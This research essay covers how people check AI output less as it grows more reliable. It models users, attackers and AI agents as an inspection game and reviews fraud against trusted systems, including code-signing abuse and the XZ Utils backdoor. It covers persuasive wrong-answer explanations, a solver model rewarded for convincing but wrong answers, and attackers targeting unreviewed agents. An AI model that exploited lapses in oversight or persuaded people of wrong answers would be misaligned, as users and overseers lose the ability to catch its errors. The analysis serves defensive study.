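*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports a field experiment that isolated the effect of reliability by varying the AI's reliability while keeping the task the same. Each of 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and tried to pick the candidates with the best mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

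Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically, and judged candidates less accurately than recruiters with worse AI. Recruiters were randomly assigned an AI and all did the same job, so the result can't be explained by more trusting people choosing the better AI or by differences in workload. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. But the experimenter told the recruiters how good their AI was, whereas most chatbot users have to infer this from months of use.

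Later work suggests that the effect can be small. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true, using an AI system's probability estimates. As in the recruiting study, participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little damage, and more precise AI estimates still improved their decisions. Participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The two experiments make it fairly likely that reliability reduces effort, but their results differ on how much this harms decisions.

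In everyday use, people learn how reliable an AI is from a series of successes and failures. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 participants, who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent and had to run automatic tests on its code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect that the tests didn't catch, and in another third it contained a defect that made the tests fail. The instructions said that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

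Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to undo the caution that a failure creates.

That result is uncertain because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Across the experiment, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% afterwards, so on average the failure had no lasting effect. But in separate interviews, several of 12 regular AI users described a pattern similar to the one in those 11 tasks. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

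#### Habit, time pressure and incentives

Habit can reduce checking even if the system never improves. Developers using Claude Code answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and nearly all of the prompts have the same answer. The decline in checking that Anthropic measured happened within single sessions, too quickly for the model to have become more reliable. Developers might approve a less reliable agent's actions almost as reflexively if it produced the same number of prompts and its mistakes did not show up in them.

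Time pressure also has a separate effect on how carefully people check. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they accepted lower-quality work when rushing and took more care when a task mattered. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. This is consistent with the Boston University students' complaint about their time limit, but it doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who missed the defect, since finding one also creates work.

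Incentives can make people scrutinize AI more. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake were more willing to override wrong AI advice. In a Wharton School study described by Scientific American, cash rewards combined with feedback on each answer made people defer to faulty AI less often but did not stop them from doing so. A firm can therefore probably get its staff to check an agent's work somewhat more by rewarding them for it.

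#### Interface design

How a system presents its work also affects what people check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who were shown how uncertain the model was about its answer reported searching the internet in 51% of cases when the answer was wrong and 40% when it was right. Without this display, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A good uncertainty signal can therefore help people focus limited checking on the answers most likely to be wrong. But this works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and a planted falsehood may not lower the model's certainty if the model has no evidence against it.

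Giving people more information about an agent's work does not always help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long record of an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged such a tool by its staff's confidence would overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

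### Would the same checks catch an attack?

Most of this evidence concerns accidental errors, but an attacker can design a false answer to pass the usual checks. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how people respond to explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. The researchers showed 205 participants 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had instructed a language model to justify the wrong answers persuasively, for example by citing statistics or reasoning step by step. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

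Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When they relied on what they already knew, their average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants were also good at distrusting wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.72 against 4.52).

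Whether a check catches an attack depends on where the checker's information comes from. If a person judges an answer by whether it sounds right, the attacker controls most of the information they are using. Checking it against something the attacker doesn't control, such as their own knowledge or a phone call to a supplier, can catch both honest mistakes and fraud. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 25% of respondents said they compare AI results with other sources, which can catch an attack unless the attacker has planted the same falsehood there too. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious. This may catch many accidental errors, but a competent attacker will try to avoid raising suspicion.

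Programmers have a similar problem with automated tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed every test participants had to run, and an attacker who knows what a firm tests for can try to create defects that pass too. As software improves, people also see fewer obvious failures, which are what most reliably makes them look more closely.

Fan and colleagues did not include honest errors, so their study can't show whether deliberate deception works better than an ordinary wrong answer with a fluent explanation. They also measured trust, and someone who rates their trust in an answer at five out of seven might still check it before spending money. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than a user would normally see, which could have made participants unusually wary.

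The study provides only weak evidence that a good record makes people easier to attack. Trust rose after long runs of answers that participants had accepted and fell after runs that they had distrusted. But the researchers counted an attack as "detected" when a participant gave a low rating, so these runs may partly separate trusting people from sceptical ones. Whether the previous answer was actually right or wrong made almost no difference to trust in the next one.

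### When checking less is rational

People who check a reliable system less are not necessarily being careless. Dell'Acqua's theoretical model shows why. A recruiter can either follow the AI or spend effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort costs C, which is less than one half. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability P. Following the AI then gives the right decision with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger, while making the effort is worth 1 − C. The effort pays only if

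C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, the recruiter should investigate a candidate who seems 85% likely to be good but accept one who seems 95% likely to be, because removing a 5% risk of error isn't worth an effort of 0.1. A more precise AI moves P closer to 0 or 1, so fewer candidates are worth investigating.

Checking AI less as it becomes more reliable can make the combined decisions of the person and the AI less accurate. A recruiter who investigates every candidate because the AI is useless is always right, as is one who investigates nobody because the AI is perfect. With an AI between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts an error that investigation would have caught. The recruiter may still be better off, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. Their employer may disagree, especially if the employer bears the losses from the mistakes.

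For some tasks, having people check AI for errors that no attacker caused may soon be worth very little. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, in their experiment, and later estimated that the best combination of people and GPT-5.6 Sol would be only negligibly more accurate than the newer model alone. But this estimate assumes that the AI's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and an attacker would disrupt that match.

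The case for checking an agent's work changes once attacks are considered. Suppose a bookkeeper spends $1 worth of time reviewing each invoice an agent prepares. If 2% of invoices contain an honest error costing $100, and the review catches all of them, it saves $2 per invoice on average and is worth doing. If the agent improves until only 0.2% contain an error, the review saves 20 cents, less than the $1 it costs, and the bookkeeper should apparently stop.

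Now suppose one invoice in 10,000 also contains a fraud that would cost $20,000. That adds $2 per invoice to the expected loss, so a review that caught every fraud would still be worth doing. But the bookkeeper could review invoices for years without finding one, so might stop anyway.

The quality of the check matters just as much. If the review caught only 13.6% of frauds, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it would save about 27 cents from fraud and 20 cents from honest errors. The bookkeeper would be right to stop reviewing, and the firm would need a different check, such as phoning the supplier whenever an invoice gives new bank details. If one invoice in 100 needed a $10 call, this would cost ten cents per invoice and might stop most of the fraud.

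Automated checks can partly make up for less human review, because they cost little per action and don't get tired. Anthropic's users may now look at fewer commands while a larger share of the dangerous ones gets stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier also gives attackers one fixed target to study, although in an outside firm's tests, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode.

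The bookkeeper also assumes that the rate of fraud stays fixed at one invoice in 10,000. If attackers learn that firms have stopped reviewing invoices, they will send more fraudulent ones, and a checking rate that was sensible last year may now be too low.

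## Where do checking and attacks settle when each side responds to the other?

A bookkeeper who assumes a fixed rate of fraud overlooks that criminals respond to how much she checks. The political scientist George Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. The paper contrasts deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't affect the chance of rain, with deciding whether to speed, which can affect how the police patrol. How much people check AI systems and how often attackers strike have to be predicted together, because each depends on the other.

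### The inspection game

An inspection game is a model in which one side chooses whether to check and the other whether to cheat. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to 1960s studies of arms control and describe later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers a simple case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay, and the operator could save money by removing the inspectors. Passengers would then stop paying, and the fines would make it worth bringing the inspectors back. Each side therefore has a reason to change its behaviour when the other's is predictable.

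The game has a resting point, called a mixed equilibrium, where one side cheats some of the time and the other checks some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing. Suppose a ticket costs $3, the fine for not having one is $60, and checking one passenger costs $1.50. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, someone who never buys a ticket pays an average of $3 a trip in fines, the same as the fare. If 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare, the average check brings in $1.50, which just covers its cost. That 2.5% could be one passenger in 40 who dodges every time while the rest never do, so individual passengers don't have to choose at random.

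*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares the situation to penalty kicks in football. A kicker who always shot left would be easy to stop, so the kicker has to mix left and right in proportions that make the goalkeeper equally likely to save the shot whichever way he dives.

Oddly, each side's behaviour at this equilibrium depends on the other side's costs and gains. The rate of ticket checks depends on what passengers stand to save and lose, while the rate of fare dodging depends on what a check costs and earns. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) concludes from this, contrary to Becker, that a heavier penalty does not reduce crime. The penalty makes crime less attractive at first, so the police have less reason to enforce the law, and they cut back until crime is as attractive as before. Crime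 ends up at its old level, with less enforcement. Tsebelis argues that reducing crime requires a change in the police's own payoffs. His result holds only if the penalty brings no benefit to whoever decides whether to check. In Munich the operator keeps the fines, so a higher fine would also make checking more profitable and would reduce fare dodging.

Laboratory evidence supports only part of this. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play potential thieves and inspectors for 30 rounds and varied the penalty for theft. The theory predicted that the heavier penalty would reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft also fell. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in these situations. The equilibrium is therefore a better guide to the direction of each side's incentives than to the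 exact rates of theft and inspection.

### How many attacks users will tolerate

The same reasoning applies to AI users and attackers. The derivation below illustrates this with the standard game and invented numbers. It is not a published finding.

Suppose checking an output costs the user c and catches every bad output, while accepting a bad one costs L. Honest errors spoil a share e of outputs, and attacks spoil a share a. A user who doesn't check expects to lose (e + a)L on each output, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The user is indifferent when

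c = (e + a)L

Solving for a gives the attack rate at equilibrium:

a* = c/L − e

The attack rate settles at c/L, where c is the cost of a check and L is the loss from an attack that a check would have caught. Below that rate, users stop checking, which draws in more attackers. If attacks are more common, users check everything and attackers leave. When a check costs $1 and the loss is $50, the rate is 2%.

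| Honest error rate | User's cost per output without attackers | Attack rate at equilibrium | User's cost per output with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.00 | 0% | $1.00 |
| 1% | $0.50 | 1% | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | $0.05 | 1.9% | $1.00 |

Users start checking only when the total share of bad outputs reaches 2%, so fewer honest errors leave room for more attacks. At an error rate of 5%, a user who didn't check would lose $2.50 per output to honest errors alone, so users check everything and attackers get nothing. At an error rate of 1%, users tolerate attacks on another 1% of outputs, and at 0.1% they tolerate attacks on 1.9%.

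The cost columns are more troubling because, with attackers, the user gains nothing from the improvement from 5% to 0.1%. Without attackers, it would cut the user's cost per output from a dollar to five cents. This is about the strongest form of the argument, and it assumes there are enough attackers to raise the attack rate to a* as soon as systems improve. Google's scan of public web pages found mostly pranks and experiments, so actual attack rates may still be far below a* for many uses. If so, users who skip checks get the full benefit of better systems, at least until more attackers arrive.

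Some passengers in Munich own a monthly ticket but forget to bring it, much as an AI system can make honest errors. Avenhaus reports that including these passengers makes no significant difference to the ticket game. Honest errors matter more for AI because they can be common enough to make checking worthwhile even without attacks, and the same checks then stop attacks.

### How much checking keeps attackers away

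The earlier profit formula covered a whole campaign and counted expected punishment as part of its cost. Here it is easier to take one attempt at a time. Let K be the cost of an attempt, G the gain if it succeeds and F the penalty if someone catches it. Suppose for now that every attempt spoils an output and that a check catches it with probability v. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − v)G − vF − K

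which is zero when

v* = (G − K)/(G + F)

With G = $200, K = $20 and F = $100, v* is 60%, so the attacker makes money if checks catch fewer than 60% of attacks and loses money if they catch more. Avenhaus derives the same kind of threshold for a state deciding whether to break an arms treaty. That model includes no expense for breaking the treaty, so K is zero and the threshold is G/(G + F), or 67% with these numbers.

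The attacker gains $200 here from an output that costs the user $50. The gain can exceed the loss because an attack doesn't have to be a simple transfer from the user to the attacker. For example, a landlord who fills an empty apartment can gain more than the tenant loses by renting it instead of a slightly better one.

As in Tsebelis's result, a higher penalty reduces checking but not attacks. If the penalty rises from $100 to $400, the share of outputs that users check (v*) falls from 60% to 30%. Attacks stay at 1.9% of outputs because the penalty does not appear in the formula for the attack rate (a*).

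The formula for the attack rate doesn't include the gain from an attack, G, either. If G doubles to $400, the checking rate v* rises to 76% and the attack rate stays the same. In the one-sided model, a larger gain always meant more profit for the attacker, but here users respond by checking more. A more valuable system therefore doesn't necessarily attract more attacks, provided users can raise v as far as they need to.

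#### When checks aren't good enough

Attacks stop being profitable when users catch 60% of them. If a check catches an attack 80% of the time, users have to check 75% of outputs to reach that level. If a check catches an attack less than 60% of the time, attacks stay profitable even when users check everything. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker would still earn about $139 per attempt against users who checked every output.

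Users then no longer limit the attack rate, and attackers can expand until they run out of systems to reach. Penalties matter again, because users have no spare checking to cut back. To deter the attacker with checks that catch 13.6% of attacks, the penalty F would have to rise from $100 to about $1,120.

As the stakes grow, users can lose the ability to deter attacks even if the quality of their checks stays the same. Checks that catch 80% of attacks can deter an attacker who gains up to $500 per success, but above $500, no amount of checking at that quality is enough. Giving an agent more valuable work is therefore fairly safe up to a point, after which the risk of attack may rise abruptly.

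*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) reaches similar conclusions in a game where an outside attacker poisons the data a network of vehicles learns from. If attacks remain profitable against a defended system and the defence prevents enough damage to justify its cost, both attack and defence continue. But defending while nobody attacks is never an equilibrium, because a defender who sees no attacks can save money by stopping, even if the defence is what deterred them.

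Users need to check less when the system is more robust. If only one attempt in five spoils an output, the attacker spends $100 for each spoiled output instead of $20, and v* falls to 33%. If only one in ten does, the attacker spends $200 to gain $200, so attacking isn't profitable even if users never check.

### Users who misjudge the attack rate

These formulas assume that users know how common attacks are. People can learn about honest errors from experience, but they rarely know the attack rate. A user who believes that attacks never happen will stop checking as soon as honest errors fall below 2%. Attackers can then push the attack rate well above 1.9% until users notice the losses. A theft appears on a bank statement, but someone who followed a slanted recommendation may never find out, and so may keep believing that attacks never happen.

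Users can also check too much. Someone alarmed by news reports might check every output of a system that nobody is attacking, spending $1 to avoid five cents' worth of accidental errors. This wastes money, but it also deters attacks on other users.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result about penalties in a model where each side lacks some information about the other, so uncertainty alone need not overturn the theory. But models of this kind usually assume that players' guesses are right on average, which is a demanding assumption for AI users. Participants in Rauhut and Junker's experiment didn't behave as the theory predicted, even though they learned after every round what the person they faced had done.

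#### Chasing instead of settling

Even well-informed players may never reach the equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which one AI model, the solver, answers problems and another audits its answers. The solver is the potential cheater, since training may reward it for persuasive but wrong answers. As in Tsebelis's game, heavier penalties for wrong answers weaken the incentive to audit. The paper also finds that the mixed equilibrium is generally not stable, so the two models don't necessarily move towards it as they learn. It proposes continually adjusting the rewards during training.

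For AI users, this suggests that checking and attack rates may cycle around 60% and 1.9%. Users may take months to adjust how much they check, while attackers find out fairly quickly whether an attack has succeeded. Users could therefore check less when attacks are rare, which could lead to a wave of attacks and then a rush to check again.

In *Trust or Check?* (March 2026), Bashir, Song and colleagues find such cycles in a model of AI users and developers. They define trust as checking a system less often. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users can adopt the product without checking, refuse it, or make their use depend on what they observe. Under one strategy, they check every time until they have seen several good results in a row (three in the simulations), then check only a quarter of the time. Strategies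 that do well spread through the population.

The model has three long-run outcomes:

- Developers make unsafe products and users stay away.
- Developers make unsafe products and users adopt them anyway, which can last only if an unsafe product is still better for users than none.
- Developers make safe products and users adopt them widely.

Bashir and colleagues regard only the last of these outcomes as desirable. It arises when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of safety, and when checking is easy enough that users can still do it at least occasionally.

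They also ran simulations with a penalty too weak to make safety worthwhile by itself. When the cost of checking was low, developers still ended up making safe products. At a medium cost, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking once products were safe, developers exploited this, and vigilant users then became common again. At a high cost, developers switched to unsafe products and most users eventually stopped using them. In separate simulations where users and developers learned from their own experience, even a small share of users who kept checking occasionally restrained developers considerably.

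In this model, the developer is the exploiting party, so only some of the findings apply to outside attackers. The cycles plausibly do, because they require only an exploiter who earns more when users stop checking. A few occasional checkers would plausibly restrain outside attackers too, though the number needed depends on what an attacker stands to gain and lose.

The model's finding on penalties applies poorly to outside attackers. In the model, an unsafe developer incurs the penalty whenever someone adopts the product, whether or not that user checks it. An outside attacker usually faces no penalty unless someone notices the attack and traces it. The rule of trusting after three good results is also much less useful against outsiders. An unsafe product in the model is unsafe every time, so a few checks expose it. But if attacks and errors together spoil 2% of outputs, three outputs in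 a row are good about 94% of the time, so a user learns almost nothing from them.

### One attacker and many users

An attacker who can't tell users apart responds only to the average level of checking. If 60% of users check everything and 40% check nothing, attackers face the same odds as if everyone checked 60% of the time.

This makes the attack rate sensitive to users who find checking difficult. Suppose checking an output costs $1 for half of users and $3 for the other half, who know less about the subject. Once the attack rate passes 1.9%, the first group checks everything, but deterrence requires 60% of users to check and this group is only half. Attacks keep rising until they reach 5.9%, when some of the second group start to check too. The attack rate is then about three times as high as if everyone could check for $1.

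Attackers may also be able to tell which users check their agents' work. An agent that answers a supplier's email within two seconds at three in the morning is probably working without a reviewer. Attackers can concentrate on agents like that, and then the checking other users do no longer protects those who don't check.

Predictable checks create a similar weakness within a single firm. The Munich treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although at equilibrium the fines should exactly cover that cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could reach them. Similarly, a firm that reviews only payments above $10,000 gives attackers a reason to ask for $9,900. Adding random checks on smaller payments would make staying below the limit less useful to them.

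The outcome also depends on the number of attackers, because the formulas assume that attackers compete until an extra attempt earns nothing. A single attacker could earn more by attacking less often. If they kept the attack rate just below 1.9%, users would never find checking worthwhile, and each attempt would earn $180. Herley observes that rival attackers hurt each other's business, which suggests that this restraint would be hard to maintain on the open web, where anyone can plant a page. It is more plausible for an attacker who has found a weakness that nobody else knows about.

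### Free riding on other people's checks

Because attackers respond to the average rate of checking, each user's checking also protects other users at no cost to them. In the example with 0.1% honest errors, users would be better off if they could all commit to checking just over 60% of outputs. Attackers would stay away, and the average user would pay about 62 cents per output instead of $1: 60 cents for checks and two cents in losses from missed errors. But once the attackers had gone, every user would have a reason to stop checking, because a $1 check would prevent an average of only five cents in losses from honest errors.

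A firm or an AI provider may be able to commit to a checking rule in a way that separate users can't. In Avenhaus's model of treaty verification, an inspector who credibly announces a checking rule in advance can induce the other side to behave legally all the time. Without the announcement, the other side would cheat some of the time. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this to an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and commits to a random schedule. The other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain. A firm with a fixed budget for random reviews should therefore keep outsiders from learning that the budget has run out. It also has to keep reviewing after a year of finding nothing, which managers may find hard to justify.

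Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a related problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Here cooperating means verifying AI output when necessary, and not cooperating means passing it on with little scrutiny to save time. Hila describes three ways in which a society could settle:

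- In delegation lock-in, careful users give up checking because they can't keep pace with those who don't.
- In stratified assurance, a lasting minority keeps verifying and prevents complete lock-in.
- In high-integrity provenance, institutions impose rules, such as requirements to record where information came from, that make careful use worthwhile.

Hila's argument is conceptual, without a test on data. It also doesn't include an outside attacker, as the harm comes from undetected errors and from people losing the ability to judge AI output. The free-riding problem still applies when there is an attacker, as does the idea that institutions can solve it by changing what individuals gain from checking.

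In a prisoner's dilemma, checking is never in a person's own interest. But when attackers respond to users, a general decline in checking attracts attacks until checking becomes worthwhile again for someone. Complete lock-in is therefore unlikely among people who bear and notice their own losses, and a lasting minority of checkers seems more plausible. People who pass AI output on to others often neither bear nor notice the losses, so lock-in remains a real possibility for them.

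### When attacks cost more than errors

So far an honest error and an attack have both cost the user $50. If an error costs L₁ and an attack costs L₂, the equilibrium attack rate becomes

a* = (c − eL₁)/L₂

With L₁ = $50, L₂ = $500 and honest errors at 0.1%, attacks fall from 1.9% of outputs to 0.19%. Attacks still cause an expected loss of 95 cents per unchecked output, because each one does ten times as much damage.

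The bookkeeper is a more extreme case, with $1 reviews and $20,000 frauds. If reviews catch every fraud and the error rate is the lower of the two given earlier, fraud settles at one invoice in 25,000. A bookkeeper who handles 5,000 invoices a year would receive one fraudulent invoice every five years, which is too seldom to learn the rate from experience. Users may therefore be worst at judging the frequency of the most damaging attacks.

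The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs their own effort against their own rewards, which differ from the employer's. A better AI system can therefore lead a rational worker to delegate more and check less than the employer would want. Even a small improvement in the system may make the worker switch abruptly from checking its output to accepting it unchecked.

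Huang and colleagues don't include attackers, who would make this conflict more expensive. Suppose an employee bears only $10 of the $50 that a bad output costs the firm. The employee starts checking only when 10% of outputs are bad, so with honest errors at 0.1%, attacks settle at 9.9% of outputs. It still takes a 60% chance of a check to keep attacks from increasing, so the employee checks as often as someone who bears the whole loss. But because more outputs are bad, those that get through cost the firm $2 when averaged over all outputs, instead of 40 cents.

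## What did attackers do when earlier systems became trusted?

The models so far predict that attackers will exploit a trusted system once people stop checking it. Criminals have done this to other systems for decades, and their record shows what they were willing to spend to gain other people's trust, what they got from it and which defences worked.

### Fraud in high-trust economies

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, argues in *Lying for Money*, a 2018 book about financial fraud, that commercial fraud depends on honest business. He bases this on what he calls the Canadian Paradox. Canada has honest businesses and well-enforced laws, yet in 1985 a writer in Forbes called Vancouver the "Scam Capital of the World". In Greece, which Davies treats as a lower-trust society, shipowners regularly agree multimillion-dollar deals on a handshake. Davies explains in an extract published by CrimeReads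 as *The Canadian Paradox* that Canadian investors are used to trusting strangers, which gives a dishonest stranger an opening. Greek shipowners, as INTHEBLACK's *The upside of commercial fraud* (2019) summarises his point, don't deal with anyone they don't know well.

Trust is useful because it reduces the need for checking. Davies compares this to the division of labour. Most investors leave checking to specialists, just as they leave pottery to potters, and assume that a publicly advertised offer is probably legitimate. The more they depend on other people's checks, the longer a fraud can run before they notice. *On Financial Fraud* (Schneier on Security, 2018) quotes a passage saying that victims of commercial fraud hand over their money voluntarily, and that status and hierarchy make it hard for them to recognise the crime.

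Davies argues that spending on checks should rise until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar of fraud. He therefore thinks it "highly unlikely that the optimal level of fraud is zero," a line quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a year on vetting suppliers, which prevents $50,000 of fraud. A second $10,000 would prevent another $12,000, and a third only $4,000, so the firm should stop at $20,000 and accept the fraud that remains.

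In practice firms may stop well short of that point. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on Davies’ “Lying for Money” (2018)* notes that a firm pays for checks every day but only occasionally discovers that a supplier has vanished, so people gradually check less. NBR's *Other people’s money* quotes Davies's observation that most of the money lost to fraud is lost in rare, large cases that come in waves, and that controls improve "one disaster at a time". These waves resemble the cycles in Bashir and colleagues' simulations.

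The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Davies works from famous frauds, and a journalist's nickname for Vancouver is weak evidence of how much Canadians lose per dollar invested. Canada splits securities regulation among half a dozen independent commissions, and international scammers have taken advantage of the gaps, which Davies mentions as a rival explanation. Trust could also reduce fraud overall, if fewer people in a trusting society are willing to cheat. A trusting society would get less of this protection online, because people anywhere can plant a web page for an AI assistant to read.

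### Code-signing certificates

Software offers more precise evidence, because criminals have put prices on one kind of trust signal, the code-signing certificate. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after verifying a software publisher's identity. The publisher then uses it to add a digital signature to a program, and Windows shows the program as coming from a verified developer instead of an unknown one. Users rely on the signature in place of inspecting the program, which hardly any of them could do, but it proves only who published the program and that nobody has altered it since.

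Attackers began to invest in real certificates after Windows started to verify them. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million malicious programs that carried signatures. In earlier years most attackers copied a signature from another program, which fails verification. From about 2012 more of them used certificates from recognised authorities, and the number of such samples was four times as high in 2017–2023 as in 2010–2016. More than three-quarters of the collection dates from after 2017, so some of that increase may reflect which samples the researchers could gather.

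#### What a signature costs

*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) followed four underground sellers and tracked one seller's online shop for 104 days in 2017. The shop sold 41 code-signing certificates for $16,150. Later prices come from Barysevich (2018), CyberInsider's *Inside the Underground Market for EV Code Signing Certificates*, and Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), which describes a service that signed customers' malware. Extended validation (EV) certificates require a stricter identity check.

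| Period | Standard certificate | EV certificate or signing service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | $700–1,000 | – | Kozák and colleagues |
| 2017 | $350–500 | $1,600–3,000 | Kozák and colleagues |
| Early 2018 | from $299 | $1,599 | Barysevich |
| Around 2024 | – | $2,000–6,500 | CyberInsider |
| 2025–26 | – | $5,000–9,500 | Microsoft |

The prices in the table don't rise steadily. Standard certificates became cheaper as more sellers entered the market, and the 2025–26 figures are for a fuller service. A higher price can mean either that certificates have become harder to get, which is good for defenders, or that they have become more useful to criminals.

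Once Windows began to rely on publishers' reputations, criminals were willing to pay for a good one. SmartScreen, a filter built into Windows, warns users about programs from publishers it has no record of, even if the signature is valid. A seller in Kozák and colleagues' study charged $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one that already had a good reputation with SmartScreen, so the reputation added as much to the price as the certificate itself. According to another seller, earning that reputation took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software.

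The benefit to buyers is less certain. SecurityWeek reports that an early seller promised 30% to 50% more successful malware installations. If that advertisement was accurate, a $400 certificate would pay for itself in a campaign that would otherwise earn $800 to $1,333, and a $9,000 signing plan in one that would otherwise earn $18,000 to $30,000. A ransomware gang can demand that much from a single victim. The operators of the signing service, whom Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, took in millions. Their customers included a gang that disguised malware as a Microsoft Teams installer and advertised it to people searching for the real program.

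#### Why the abuse continued

Several reforms made certificates harder to steal or misuse, but attackers adapted to most of them. Since June 2023, publishers have had to keep their signing keys in secure hardware, which makes it harder to copy a key from a hacked computer (Entrust, *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys*, 2022). But many sellers obtain certificates by impersonating companies, and CyberInsider reports that they courier the hardware to the buyer or provide remote access to it.

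Since March 2026, certificates can last at most 460 days, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding the CA/Browser Forum Code Signing Requirements*. This probably won't inconvenience criminals much, judging by Zhao and colleagues' data. Among abused certificates that attackers had obtained directly from an authority, 84% already lasted only about a year, since short terms are cheaper and the attacker expects to lose the certificate anyway. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted 72 hours. A signature with a trusted timestamp also remains valid after the certificate expires.

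Authorities can revoke a certificate once they learn of the abuse, but they had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates used to sign malware in Zhao and colleagues' collection. About 39% of the rest may no longer be revocable, typically because the authority's own issuing certificate has expired. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, first detected the malicious programs an average of 51 days after they were signed.

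Fox Tempest also shows that a good record does not keep attackers away. In data ending in 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that Microsoft certificates were much rarer in malware than in ordinary software, which they interpreted as a possible sign of effective prevention. By May 2025, Fox Tempest was selling signatures made with Microsoft's signing service. Its operators created hundreds of accounts, probably with stolen American and Canadian identities. They may have chosen Microsoft because Windows users trust its certificates, or because the service could supply certificates in bulk.

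Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the company seized the group's website, shut down hundreds of its virtual machines and revoked its certificates. Customers complained about losing access, and the operators tried to move these customers to another company's signing service. Other criminals attacked a certificate authority directly. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they got into the systems of DigiCert, a leading authority, through a screenshot attached to a support request. The Hacker News reports that researchers linked the April 2026 break-in to part of a Chinese cybercrime group.

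### The XZ Utils backdoor

Some attackers earn trust themselves instead of buying it. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In 2021 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. Some Linux systems loaded part of it into the software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so whoever controlled XZ Utils could reach far more valuable targets. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, think the attackers probably chose it because it was heavily used and had little oversight.

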